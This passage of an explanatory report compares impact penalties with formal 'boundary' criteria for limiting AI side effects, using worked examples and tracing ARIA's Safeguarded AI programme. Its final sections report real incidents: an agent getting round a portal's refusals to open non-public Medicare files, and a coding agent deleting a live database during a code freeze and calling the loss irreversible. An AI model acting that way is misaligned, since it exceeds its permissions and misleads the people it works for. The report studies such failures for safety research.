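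This answers part of Armstrong and Levinstein's worry about setting the penalty by trial and error, but only where errors are survivable. The adjustment relies on losses that have already occurred, so it suits frequent small mistakes better than a single irreversible one. Someone must also be able to recognise a loss, whereas the original AUP was meant to work without anyone saying what counts as damage.

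Two other papers from 2026 rely on designers in a similar way. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts β times a harm rate from the outcome, with harm measured against a reference action. This works like an impact penalty, but it penalizes harm instead of change in general. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which concerns insurance for AI agents, still compares each action with a no-op and checks whether the agent could easily reverse the result, but it counts only changes to things that a contract lists, such as financial ledgers, databases and messages to third parties. For an agent that sends emails and makes payments, such a list is easier to apply than an average over all possible states. But it misses whatever the contract leaves out, which is the problem that general impact measures were supposed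 to solve.

Another criticism, which *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises, is that both AUP and the future-tasks method preserve the agent's own options. The paper's alternative applies similar reasoning about safe futures to harm suffered by the person affected.

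## What would it mean for an AI to respect a boundary?

Attainable utility preservation starts from the AI's own options, whereas boundary proposals start from the person the AI might affect. Anyone using a boundary proposal has to say where a person ends and her surroundings begin, and how to tell when an influence has crossed that line by the wrong route. Critch gives the most detailed answer. Dalrymple builds on Critch's mathematics but proposes a different way to judge individual acts.

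### Inside, actions, senses and surroundings

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* describes the world completely at each time step. Each description depends only on the one before it, as in the Markov decision processes used in research on impact measures. Critch splits the description into four parts.

| Part | Critch's name | Example for a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V | viscera (the inside) | organs, thoughts, memories |
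| A | active boundary (actions) | speech, movements of the hands |
| P | passive boundary (senses) | light on the retina, sound at the eardrum |
| E | environment | the room, the robot, everything else |

The inside mainly controls A, and the surroundings mainly control P. The four parts cover everything without overlapping, but they are features of the world and need not be separate regions of space.

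Influence normally runs in a loop, in which the surroundings affect the senses, the senses affect the inside, the inside produces actions, and the actions change the surroundings. Critch also lets actions and senses affect each other directly, as when a person hears her own voice. A perfect boundary would block the surroundings from directly influencing the inside or the actions, and the inside from directly influencing the surroundings or the senses. A robot that speaks to someone stays within the loop, but if it grabs her hand and moves it, the robot, as part of her surroundings, directly influences her actions.

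Critch is defining living systems, so he adds that the inside and the boundary together must make decisions that keep this arrangement going. A thermos flask also separates an inside from an outside, but it does not qualify because it does nothing to keep itself intact.

### Infiltration and exfiltration

No real boundary is perfect, so Critch measures how much it leaks. He uses conditional mutual information, written Mut(X; Y | Z), which is the amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. The unit is the bit, and the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds is worth one bit. His two measures are

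Infil(φ) = Aggₜ Mut((Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁); Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Exfil(φ) = Aggₜ Mut((Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁); Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

Here φ is a probability distribution over possible histories of the world, and Agg combines the values for all time steps into one number, such as their average or maximum.

The infiltration formula can be understood through an observer who knows everything about a person's inside, actions and senses at this moment. Infiltration is how much better the observer could predict the person's next inner state and next action by also looking at her surroundings. If the surroundings reach her only through her senses, looking at them adds nothing, and infiltration is zero. For exfiltration, the observer knows the surroundings, senses and actions, and tries to predict the next state of the surroundings and senses. Exfiltration is how much looking inside the person as well would improve that prediction.

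Suppose a robot tosses a fair coin and, if it lands heads, injects a woman with a sedative through a needle too fine to feel. Nothing in her body or senses beforehand shows whether she is about to fall asleep, but the coin does, so the infiltration at that step is one bit. If the robot instead calls out "heads", she hears the result before it affects her. An observer who knows what she heard learns nothing more from the coin, so infiltration stays at zero even if the news changes everything she does next.

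Exfiltration is information flowing the other way, out of her without passing through her actions. If she silently picks one of eight equally likely words and a brain scanner displays it, exfiltration is three bits. If she says the word aloud instead, it is zero, because speaking is an action. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plain-language account of Critch's post, connects exfiltration with privacy.

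A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. When infiltration and exfiltration are both zero, actions and senses together form a Markov blanket from each time step to the next. Critch calls a real boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is directed because it has one channel inward and another outward.

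### What the formulas leave to the user

Critch leaves the choice of Agg open, but both the average and the maximum have problems. If the robot injects the woman once in a thousand time steps, average infiltration is only 0.001 bits, so a serious assault adds little to the average if she lives a long time without another. The maximum is one bit however long she lives, but once the robot has caused a one-bit breach, further breaches of the same size don't increase it. The unreachability penalty has the same fault, which makes it useless after the first broken vase.

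The choice of φ matters even more. Suppose the robot is certain to inject her. An observer who knows this will already expect her to fall asleep, so looking at the robot adds no information, and infiltration is zero. Infiltration from the injection is above zero only if φ also includes histories in which the robot leaves her alone.

A distribution can also be too simple to reveal where the boundaries are. In the Game of Life, a glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. If φ contains only histories with a single glider on an empty board, many arbitrary ways of dividing the board would have low infiltration, because nothing disturbs anything. To pick out the glider as a unit, φ has to include collisions and other disturbances, and someone has to decide which disturbances are realistic. An alternative is to intervene on a causal model of the world by changing the surroundings,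 holding the senses fixed, and checking whether the inside changes. This would detect even an injection that was certain to happen.

Finding the variables is hard too. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, a post about locating agents in raw data, notes that no fixed set of raw observations can serve as an agent's blanket, because the agent moves. It suggests using features that stay the same as the agent moves. A reply in a discussion of *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* similarly says that the blanket can be any variable that statistically separates inside from outside, and need not be a fixed set of nodes in a diagram. Critch's definition allows for this because his four parts are features, but he gives no procedure for finding them.

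*Unsupervised Agent Discovery* also points out that all real boundaries leak. A robot that rolls past someone warms her very slightly, so a rule of exactly zero infiltration would forbid it from coming near her. Designers therefore have to choose a threshold, much as they choose β for an impact penalty, although the threshold still acts as a constraint.

Infiltration also describes the condition of a boundary without identifying what caused a leak. Either a virus or a robot can raise it, so to judge an AI's act, designers need to know what that act contributed.

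### Dalrymple's prediction-error criterion

Dalrymple's criterion, which is designed to judge acts, resembles a part of Critch's definition that concerns decision-making. Critch describes a living system by a decision rule, which takes the system's current inner state, actions and senses and gives probabilities for its next inner state and action. The surroundings are not an input to the rule, so it cannot perfectly describe a system that they affect other than through its senses.

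Critch suggests measuring the rule's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities a model predicts with the true ones. The rule predicts the person from her own side of the boundary. By a standard result in information theory, the smallest average error any such rule can achieve at a given step equals the infiltration, or leak through the boundary, at that step.

Dalrymple distinguishes two models of the world. One is a concrete physical model, detailed enough to include the syringe and the chemistry of the sedative. The other is an abstract causal model in which a person has senses, an inner state and actions, and the boundary is a division within that model. An act pierces the boundary if, according to the physical model, it makes the abstract model's predictions worse relative to those of the best rival model that uses the same variables but allows any influence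 to cross the boundary.

Dalrymple gives the criterion in words. It could be written as

piercing(a) = [L(M, a) − L(M⁺, a)] − [L(M, ∅) − L(M⁺, ∅)]

M is the abstract model, M⁺ is its rival, and L is a model's prediction error when the AI takes action a or the no-op ∅. To test an action, designers would run the physical model once with the action and once without it. In each run, they would compare the predictions of M and M⁺ with what happens to the person, and take the difference between the two errors. The action pierces the boundary if that difference is larger with the action than without it.

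In this invented example, a model's error is its surprise in bits, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. M gives the woman a 99% chance of staying awake for the next minute.

| The AI's act | What she does | Error of M | Error of M⁺ | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | stays awake | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Injects a sedative unnoticed | falls asleep | 6.64 | 0.01 | 6.63 |
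| Shouts "Fire!" | runs outside | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Offers tea or coffee | picks one at random | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The injection scores 6.63 and pierces the boundary. The shout changes her behaviour far more visibly than an offer of tea, but M includes what she hears, so it predicts that she will probably run. Her choice of drink shows why the criterion needs the rival model, M⁺. M predicts the choice poorly, but M⁺ does no better even with access to the whole room, so the error comes from her own unpredictability.

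The injection gets the same score even if it was certain to happen, because M describes how people ordinarily function. This avoids one weakness of Critch's formula, but the score then depends heavily on what M contains. If M covers only what happens in a person's body, locking her in a room might cause no error. Dalrymple thinks confinement would probably count as piercing, because a model of ordinary life includes people's ability to walk to places nearby.

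Like impact measures, the criterion compares the act with a counterfactual, though it compares a different quantity, so it inherits several of the difficulties with baselines. A slow poison causes no error in the first minute, so designers would have to simulate both futures over a longer period, much as Turner and colleagues do with their inaction rollouts. For the AI driving on a winding road, sedating a passenger while steering safely would look like an improvement on the crash that would follow if the AI did nothing.

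Even the treatment of time is unsettled. Critch's formalism uses a single clock for the whole world, which Dalrymple calls "clearly inadequate" in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a written dialogue (davidad is his online name). He would prefer to record only which events causally precede which others. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher who has developed related mathematics, wants a definition that does not depend on time at all. Dalrymple suspects this may be necessary but expects it to be even harder to work out.

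### Whose boundaries?

Neither formula specifies which systems deserve protection. A bacterium has a boundary by Critch's definition, so an AI that respected every such boundary could not wash a floor. In the dialogue, Dalrymple agrees that he mainly means the boundaries of humans, and to some degree those of animals, plants and perhaps institutions and nations. He wants to express certain moral prohibitions mathematically, above all those against harming people and disrespecting their autonomy.

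More ambitiously, Dalrymple hopes to prevent an AI from excluding humans from cooperation. An AI might predict people so well that it treated them as part of the environment when it made agreements with others. Designers could use boundaries to identify the humans in the AI's world-model, then define a cooperative game in which each of them is a player. Dalrymple says he has not thought much about this idea.

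One reader of the dialogue replied that some boundaries depend on choice. Property rights and the powers of a town vary with law and custom, so an AI could not discover them from statistics alone. The reader also asked how much ethanol one person can give another before it becomes a violation, and when a baby acquires its own boundary. A threshold on infiltration would settle the ethanol question, but someone would have to choose the threshold first.

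### Consent

A surgeon scores very badly on every measure described so far, because she anaesthetises a patient, cuts through his skin and removes a tumour, and hardly any of this reaches him through his senses. Dalrymple uses this case to explain that his own proposal lacks a way to recognise consent. If an AI protected boundaries without recognising consent, neither the patient nor the surgeon could stop it from blocking the operation.

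Dalrymple wants "boundary protocols", which would let agents open their boundaries to each other safely. He attributes the idea to Critch and thinks it would be strictly better than his own current version if it works. But he does not see how to fill in the mathematics, and he hoped Critch could write down how to begin.

One starting point is Critch's example of two paramecia (single-celled organisms), Alex and Bailey. Alex opens its membrane to exchange DNA. If Bailey's decision rule keeps operating and leads Bailey to open its membrane too, DNA crosses both boundaries without violating either. On this account, a crossing is acceptable when it follows from the decision rule of the system whose boundary opens.

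This suggests an order of events for the operation. The patient hears the surgeon explain the procedure, thinks about it and agrees. Infiltration has been low so far, so the decision is his own. The surgeon cuts only after he agrees. If she had drugged him to get his agreement, she would have violated his boundary before he spoke.

This is a plausible account of what makes consent valid, but it isn't yet a protocol. Under anaesthetic the patient can't change his mind, so his consent has to cover a period when his decision rule is barely running. It also has to permit removing the tumour but not everything else the surgeon could do while the patient is asleep. Neither infiltration nor prediction error can capture these limits, because both measure how much crosses the boundary, regardless of what the patient agreed to.

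Another of Critch's examples is the embryo, whose cells open channels to one another and, through this exchange, build a body that none of them could build alone. He hopes that an abstract account of when cells open and close these channels would help explain when people should let others change their preferences, which he also regards as opening a boundary. He describes an AI as resisting correction if it defends its own processing too well for humans to change it, so designers would need to specify when it should open its boundary to them.

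### Scope

Critch's example of an electrician shows how people already limit consent in practice. The electrician may enter a customer's house only if she lets him in, and he may then affect the rest of her life only through the agreed repair. He may not sneak in later to unplug the living-room heater, even if this would prevent an electrical fault.

Suppose an electrician finds a way to make a customer's broken thermostat send email from her account, and uses it to ask her mother to bring some wire cutters. Critch counts this as a violation because thermostats are not supposed to send email and electricians are not supposed to use the customer's account, even though the message concerns electrical work and might speed up the repair. But Critch does not want boundaries so strict that they forbid the electrician from joking about a television series he overhears her discussing, although that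 is outside his job.

He calls an agent that works this way a scoped consequentialist. It chooses actions for their results, as any consequentialist does, but both its actions and its reasoning must stay within its scope. A job description can similarly limit what a worker should think about as well as what he may do. For an AI, this would exclude planning how to get into the customer's email, even if the AI never carried out the plan.

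The electrician example makes the aim clear, but Critch gives no formula for scope. People who hire an electrician rely on knowing what electrical repairs normally involve. An AI would need the same knowledge, or a contract detailed enough to replace it. Such a contract has the same weakness as the contract-based penalty for insured AI agents, which doesn't cover anything the contract leaves out.

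### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

Dalrymple wanted a formal notion of boundaries for a larger plan, which he published under his online name, davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). The plan is to use powerful AI to end what he calls the acute risk period without creating catastrophic risks. Humans and AI systems would together build a mathematical model of the world that people could understand. Stakeholders would express what they want in the language of that model. An AI would search for a suitable policy, and a separate program, called a model checker, would prove bounds on how the policy would perform in the model before anyone deployed it.

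Such a proof needs a formal statement of what counts as safe. According to the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" refers to what is permitted or forbidden), people can find a workable one. It would use a set of understandable features of finite histories in the world-model that meets two conditions. If all the features stay near zero, humanity very probably avoids an existential catastrophe, and technology within scientific reach can very probably keep them there. Boundary violations are Dalrymple's leading candidates for these features. In 2022 he was optimistic, largely because of the progress Critch and Garrabrant had made in formalising boundaries.

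The deontic hypothesis is one of four on which the architecture depends. The other three are that the world-model captures enough of the important dynamics accurately, that the proofs become feasible soon enough, and that time limits on the AI's task keep it from locking in an outcome. If the deontic hypothesis fails, the others are of limited use because the checker would be proving the wrong thing.

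*Safety First*, an explanation of the hypothesis, argues that safety requires only that actively harmful outcomes do not occur, which should be easier to specify than everything people value. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* describes leaving boundaries unpierced as a good part of safety but not all of it, and Dalrymple agrees that designers would have to specify some things separately, such as clean air and water.

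Dalrymple also claims that if any of the four hypotheses is false, people would find out before deployment, so the plan would fail without causing a disaster. This claim is least convincing for the deontic hypothesis, because a model checker can show that a policy keeps every listed feature near zero, but not that the list includes every serious harm. As a safeguard, his plan would use AI assistants to look for futures that satisfy the current specification but that people would strongly reject, so that people could correct the specification. The proofs don't guarantee that the assistants would search well enough to find the important omissions.

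The draft leaves it somewhat unclear whether the AI should only refrain from violating boundaries or also prevent others from violating them. According to a footnote, while the AI is building planetary-scale infrastructure, only the counterfactual impact of its own actions on the features would count. But Dalrymple has also proposed a "night watchman" AI whose utility depends on the citizen whose boundaries are worst violated, or who falls furthest short of basic resources. That AI would have a reason to stop one person from attacking another, perhaps by force, while an AI scored only on its own impact would not.

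### From boundaries to verified software

In March 2024 Dalrymple wrote in a note on the draft that his new research programme had largely superseded it. Dalrymple (2024) described that programme in *Safeguarded AI*, written for ARIA, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme kept the world-model, the formal specification and the proof. A "gatekeeper" built from these parts would let an autonomous AI operate only within agreed limits. Early demonstrations would be in areas such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials.

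The example specification in that document concerns injury and does not mention boundaries. It caps the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. It still compares the outcome with inaction, but instead of checking whether a boundary was crossed, it uses a predicate such as "injured", which experts would define for each application. Someone therefore has to list the relevant harms, though a general boundary criterion was supposed to make much of that list unnecessary.

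The programme then moved further from its original plan. By November 2025, ARIA had called off its search for a machine-learning team shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he had expected, and he now thought many of the capabilities he had planned to fund would arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the machine-learning work to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. It later dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, Dalrymple has become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann now directs the £59 million programme.

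*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, describes a programme that runs until the end of 2027 and now aims to build an open-source toolkit that many AI agents can use to produce software and other designs with proofs of correctness. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The plan still includes, as an example specification, a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing, but it has no criterion for the boundaries of people or other agents.

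As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an AI system that enforces Critch's measures or Dalrymple's criterion, or an experiment that tests whether either one reduces harm. The evidence for boundary respect therefore consists of definitions and examples, while relative reachability and AUP have been tested in simulated worlds. A first test seems feasible in a gridworld with a simulated person, where researchers could compute infiltration exactly and see which acts a threshold would forbid. But the researchers would be telling the AI where the person ends and the surroundings begin, which an AI in a real home would have to work out itself.

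## When do the two approaches judge the same action differently?

The two approaches agree about many actions. Both allow a robot to push a chair aside, and both count it against the robot if it kills someone. Impact measures do so because death is irreversible, and boundary respect does so because killing crosses the victim's boundary. The approaches disagree when an action is hard to reverse but intrudes on nobody, such as the box-carrying robot breaking an ownerless vase to save time. They also disagree when an action is intrusive but easy to reverse, such as the robot locking a person in a room to save time.

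The disagreement comes from a few differences in how the approaches work.

| Question | Impact measures | Boundary respect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose abilities count? | the AI's own | those of the protected person or agent |
| What do designers protect? | everything the AI could still reach or achieve | particular regions, such as a person's body, thoughts and actions |
| Does the route of an influence matter? | no, only the resulting change | yes, because the senses are an acceptable route in |
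| Does consent matter? | no | yes, though no formula yet expresses it |
| Can enough reward outweigh a breach? | yes, because impact is a penalty | no, because the boundary is a constraint |

An impact measure compares only the actual state with a baseline state. How a change came about and whether anyone agreed to it therefore do not affect the result, unless designers include a record of events in the state.

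Whether reward can outweigh a breach depends more on how designers usually set up each approach than on the mathematics. Impact measures can already be constraints, as in the rule that an agent must always be able to return to its starting state, which Krakovna and colleagues found too inflexible. Designers could likewise turn infiltration into a penalty by subtracting a fixed amount of reward per bit. An AI with that penalty would confine people whenever the task's reward outweighed the penalty.

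### The vase and the door under impact measures

The vase is either intact or broken and the door is either unlocked or locked, which makes four possible states. The AI can break the vase but can't mend it. It can lock or unlock the door, and each of its actions takes one step. A person without a key is inside the room. The four states contain no information about her.

At the start, the vase is intact and the door is unlocked. Nothing changes unless the AI acts, so this starting state is also the stepwise inaction baseline for the AI's first action, and inaction rollouts don't affect the results.

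Without discounting, the relative reachability penalty depends only on which states the AI can still reach. From the baseline, it can reach all four. Breaking the vase makes two of them unreachable, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. After locking the door, the AI can still reach all four because it can unlock the door again, so the penalty is 0.

With a reachability discount of 0.9, a state one step away has reachability 0.9 and a state two steps away has 0.81.

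| State to be reached | From the baseline | After breaking the vase | After locking the door |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact, unlocked | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Intact, locked | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Broken, unlocked | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Broken, locked | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Only the losses count towards the average, so breaking the vase gives (1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.475 and locking the door gives (0.1 + 0.09)/4 = 0.0475.

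For attainable utility, suppose designers choose two auxiliary reward functions. One gives the AI 1 point for every step on which the vase is intact, and the other gives 1 point for every step on which the door is unlocked. With a discount factor of 0.9, a point on every step from now on is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Breaking the vase reduces the first value from 10 to 0 and leaves the second at 10, so the average change is (10 + 0)/2 = 5. Locking the door leaves the first value at 10 and reduces the second only from 10 to 9, because the AI could unlock the door again after missing one point. The average change is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.

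With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the vase counts ten times as much as the locked door under both measures. The ratio is 1/(1 − γ) for any γ below 1, so it rises to 100 when γ is 0.99. The door therefore matters less relative to the vase as designers give more weight to the distant future.

This ratio affects what the robot does. Suppose either shortcut saves three steps and each step subtracts 1 point from the robot's reward. With discounted relative reachability, the robot avoids breaking the vase if β is above 3/0.475, or about 6.3, but leaves the door alone only if β is above 3/0.0475, or about 63. At any value in between, it walks around the vase and locks the person in. Designers could set β above 63, but then the robot would do a task that required an irreversible change as large as breaking the vase only if the task were worth more than about 30 points. Without discounting, the robot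 locks her in whatever the value of β.

As with the door left open to the wind, the stepwise baseline gives the robot no reason to undo what it has done. The robot gets no further penalty for leaving her locked in, but it is penalized for unlocking the door, by 0.0475 under relative reachability and 0.5 under attainable utility. Only a version of attainable utility that ignores gains would let the robot unlock the door without a penalty. The inaction baseline does better because its penalty continues until the robot unlocks the door.

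Designers might try to correct the ranking by giving the door more weight. In attainable utility, this works if the reward function for the unlocked door has more than ten times the weight of the one for the vase. But the designers must then already know that the door matters more, and impact measures were meant to work without that kind of knowledge.

The correction barely works in relative reachability. Breaking the vase removes the state in which the vase is intact and the door unlocked, so extra weight on unlocked doors also raises the penalty for breaking the vase. Locking would score higher than breaking only if the state with a broken vase and an unlocked door had more than ten times the combined weight of the two states with an intact vase. Someone who only wanted the person to be free would have little reason to choose such weights.

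### The vase and the door under boundary criteria

Breaking the vase breaches no boundary. The vase belongs to nobody, and it has no inside that it actively maintains, so it isn't a living system by Critch's definition. If the person hears it break, the sound reaches her through her senses. (This assumes that no shard hits her.)

The door is harder to judge. Suppose that at each step the person chooses to be in the room or out of it, with equal chance. While the door is unlocked, a simple model that predicts she will be wherever she chooses is always right. Once the robot locks her in, the model is wrong whenever she chooses to leave, which is half the time.

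Dalrymple's prediction-error criterion is meant to detect this. Suppose the model gives a 99% probability that she will be where she chose to be. Its error is 0.01 bits when she chooses to stay in the locked room and 6.64 bits when she chooses to leave, averaging about 3.3 bits. A second model that also has the lock's state as input has an error of about 0.01 bits. The robot's action has widened the gap between the models from zero to about 3.3 bits, so it pierces the boundary.

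That score depends on how often she wants to leave. If she chooses to go out only 1% of the time, it falls to about 0.07 bits, even though she is just as unable to leave. If she gives up and stops choosing to leave, her position matches her choice again and the error disappears. Designers could avoid this by testing the model against choices she might make as well as those she does make. That would protect what she is able to do, which is closer to what most people mean by freedom.

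With Critch's measure, the result depends on which part of the world her position belongs to. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* defines infiltration as how much knowing the environment improves a prediction of her next inner state and action.

If her position counts as part of the environment, infiltration is 0 and her boundary is intact, though her environment has become less convenient. The lock affects where she ends up, but it affects what she thinks and which way she tries to walk only through what she sees and feels.

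If her position counts as one of her own action variables, infiltration can be 0.5 bits. Suppose the lock is equally likely to be on or off, she can't perceive it, and she chooses to stay or leave with equal probability. An observer knows her choice and wants to predict her next position. If she has chosen to stay, she will be in the room whether the lock is on or off, so looking at the lock adds 0 bits. If she has chosen to leave, her position depends entirely on the lock, so looking at it adds 1 bit. The average is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits.

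Even this result holds only while she doesn't know the door is locked. If she watches the bolt slide across, her senses already carry that information, so the observer gains nothing by looking at the lock and infiltration falls to 0, although she is just as confined. The same happens once she has tried the door and failed to open it, because her memory now records that it is locked. After that, staying in the room for a week adds no more infiltration than staying for a minute.

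This feature would be hard to remove from the formula, because it keeps ordinary obstacles from counting as violations. A wall also prevents people from walking where they like. If position is an action, counting visible obstacles as infiltration would make every wall a continuous violation.

Critch counts features as part of a person's actions if her inside primarily controls them. That seems to favour treating her position as an action, since adults in everyday life mostly decide where they are. But locking the door takes that control away, so a designer who sorted the variables after the robot had acted might put her position in the environment and find no breach. The designer therefore has to sort the variables based on her normal condition, before anyone interferes with it.

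| Criterion | Breaking the vase | Locking the door |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative reachability, no discounting | 0.5 | 0 |
| Relative reachability, discount 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.0475 |
| Attainable utility, discount 0.9 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Prediction error of "position follows choice" | 0 | 3.3 bits |
| Infiltration, position as environment | 0 | 0 |
| Infiltration, position as action, lock hidden | 0 | 0.5 bits |
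| Infiltration, position as action, lock visible | 0 | 0 |

The criteria use different units, so only the two scores for the same criterion are comparable. Every impact measure ranks breaking the vase as the worse of the two actions. None of the boundary criteria count breaking the vase as a violation, but they give different results for the door. The instruction "The AI must respect boundaries" is therefore still ambiguous, because two teams could both claim to have implemented it when only one team's robot would leave the door unlocked.

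### Changing one detail at a time

Small changes to the example show which facts affect each approach's judgment. The boundary verdicts below assume that confinement without consent is a violation, as it is under "position follows choice". The relative reachability scores use the discount of 0.9.

| What the AI does | Relative reachability | Boundary respect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaks an ownerless vase | 0.475 | no breach |
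| Breaks a vase that the person owns | 0.475 | breach, if her boundary includes her property |
| Locks an empty room | 0.0475 | no breach |
| Locks the person in | 0.0475 | breach |
| Locks the person in because she asked for it | 0.0475 | no breach |
| Locks the person in and cannot unlock the door | 0.475 | breach |
| Persuades her to stay, with the door unlocked | 0 | no breach |
| Secretly sedates her so that she stays | 0 | breach |

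The penalty for locking the door is the same whether the room holds a person or only furniture, and whether or not the person has a key. It rises tenfold if the AI can't unlock the door, because the AI then loses the two unlocked states for good, just as it loses the two intact states by breaking the vase.

Sedation scores 0 because it moves neither the vase nor the bolt. This is partly because the model is so small. If its states also included whether she was awake, sedating her would probably receive some penalty. But the penalty would be the same if she had asked the robot for a sleeping pill and ended up in the same condition.

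Under boundary respect, the verdict also depends on who owns the vase and what the person requested, even when the physical result is the same. This makes the approach more sensitive to things people care about, but also harder to apply, because a robot can see a vase more easily than it can tell who owns it.

The two approaches differ in the opposite direction when an AI adds a second lock to a door that someone else has already locked with a person inside. Unlocking the door now takes the AI one more step, so discounted relative reachability gives a small penalty. The prediction-error score is 0, because the person already couldn't leave and the second lock doesn't make the model's predictions any worse. Dalrymple accepts this result for a person who is already imprisoned. But it looks like a mistake if the second lock would later delay her rescue, and designers would have to simulate that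 later period to notice the delay.

### An agent in a government portal

The two criteria also give different verdicts on two real incidents, much as they do for the door and the vase. The news reports on these incidents do not use impact measures or formal boundaries, so the classification below is this report's interpretation.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent was researching public medical spending, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident in September, he said no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage.

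Government documents released in November give more detail. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes from OpenAI's notice to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created one small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, deleted data or kept any access.

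Relative reachability would give this a score close to zero. The only reported change to the portal was the test file, and nothing suggests that the file made any state of the world unreachable. Attainable utility might give a higher score, because it can also penalise gains in what an agent can do, and an agent that has learned how a system is set up may be able to do more with it later. The higher score would depend on whether any of the auxiliary goals used the portal, and goals chosen at random might not.

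Under boundary respect, the main issue is whether the agent had permission. Albanese said the portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests and the agent had found a way around this. If so, the agent crossed a boundary that the portal's owner had made clear, however little it changed. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and the entry "unauthorised", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

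Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, raised some doubt about the refusals, reporting that archived copies of the website suggested it might have been open to any visitor. In that case, the agent could have used an entrance the owner had left open, perhaps by mistake, and it would be much less certain that the agent crossed a boundary. Documents released later make this explanation less likely. OpenAI's notice described a security vulnerability, and Services Australia's staff confirmed that one existed. The impact score is the same in either case, since the agent read the same files and left the same test file behind.

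Critch's formulas may not determine whether a boundary was violated. A web server's actions consist largely of sending out data, so if the non-public files left as ordinary replies, exfiltration as the formulas define it could be zero. The answer then depends on what the owner had agreed to release, and the formulas have no term for that. A government portal is also an unusual candidate for boundary protection because it belongs to an institution, and Dalrymple includes institutions only tentatively.

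Neither approach would detect a failed attempt. According to Information Age, the agent had earlier tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian body, the Institute of Health and Welfare. If the attempt changed nothing and no information crossed the boundary, both the impact and the leak were close to zero, even though the attempt was useful evidence of what the agent was about to do.

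The Australian government's response fits the boundary view better. In November it accepted the recommendations of a review prompted by the incident, including a duty on AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government would have had little to respond to if it had considered only lasting damage to the portal.

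### An agent that deleted a database

The second incident happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software (Nolan, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, 2025). Lemkin said he had told it not to change any code without permission (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*, 2025).

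The agent already had access to the database it damaged, so it had no need to break in. Lemkin had kept the database, which held business contacts, inside Replit and asked the agent to build an application around it. The agent was supposed to work with the database, but for other purposes.

An impact measure looks well suited to this case, since deleting a database makes every state that includes its records unreachable unless someone can restore them. However, the size of the penalty depends on whether the records can be restored. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent when it told him the deletion could not be undone. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that returned the whole project, including the database, to an earlier checkpoint. The blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* states that Replit recovered the data, though it gives little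 detail.

The deletion therefore resembles either the vase or the door, depending on who could reverse it and who knew that. If the agent calculated the penalty from its own beliefs and believed the loss was permanent, the penalty would be high. If it knew about the rollback and could start one itself, the penalty would be much lower. If only Lemkin could start one, the agent's own reachability would still fall sharply, even though the data's owner could get it back. A rollback may also cause a new loss, because it discards later work.

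Under boundary respect, the verdict depends on how designers treat consent. If the rule only forbids the agent to enter places it has not been let into, the agent would not have broken it, because Lemkin had given it access. If the rule limits consent to particular acts, the agent would have broken it, because the freeze withdrew permission to make changes. The same distinction applies to Critch's electrician if a customer lets him into her house to repair a socket and he throws away her address book, which she never agreed to.

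The narrower form of consent seems clearly right in this case, but it requires more of the agent. To stay out of the Medicare files, an agent mainly has to recognise a refusal and stop. To leave Lemkin's database alone, it has to remember a temporary instruction, work out that deleting data is one of the changes he meant to forbid, and follow the instruction even though it still has access. An impact penalty requires none of this. It would have given the agent a reason not to delete the records even if Lemkin had forgotten to announce a freeze, provided the agent expected the loss to be hard to reverse.

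## Which harms can a low-impact AI still do?

An impact penalty might have protected Lemkin's records because losing them would have reduced the agent's own options somewhat. Many harms take away few or none of an AI's options. In other cases, the penalty is measured against a baseline worse than the harm, or the AI earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty.

### Harm that leaves the AI's options intact

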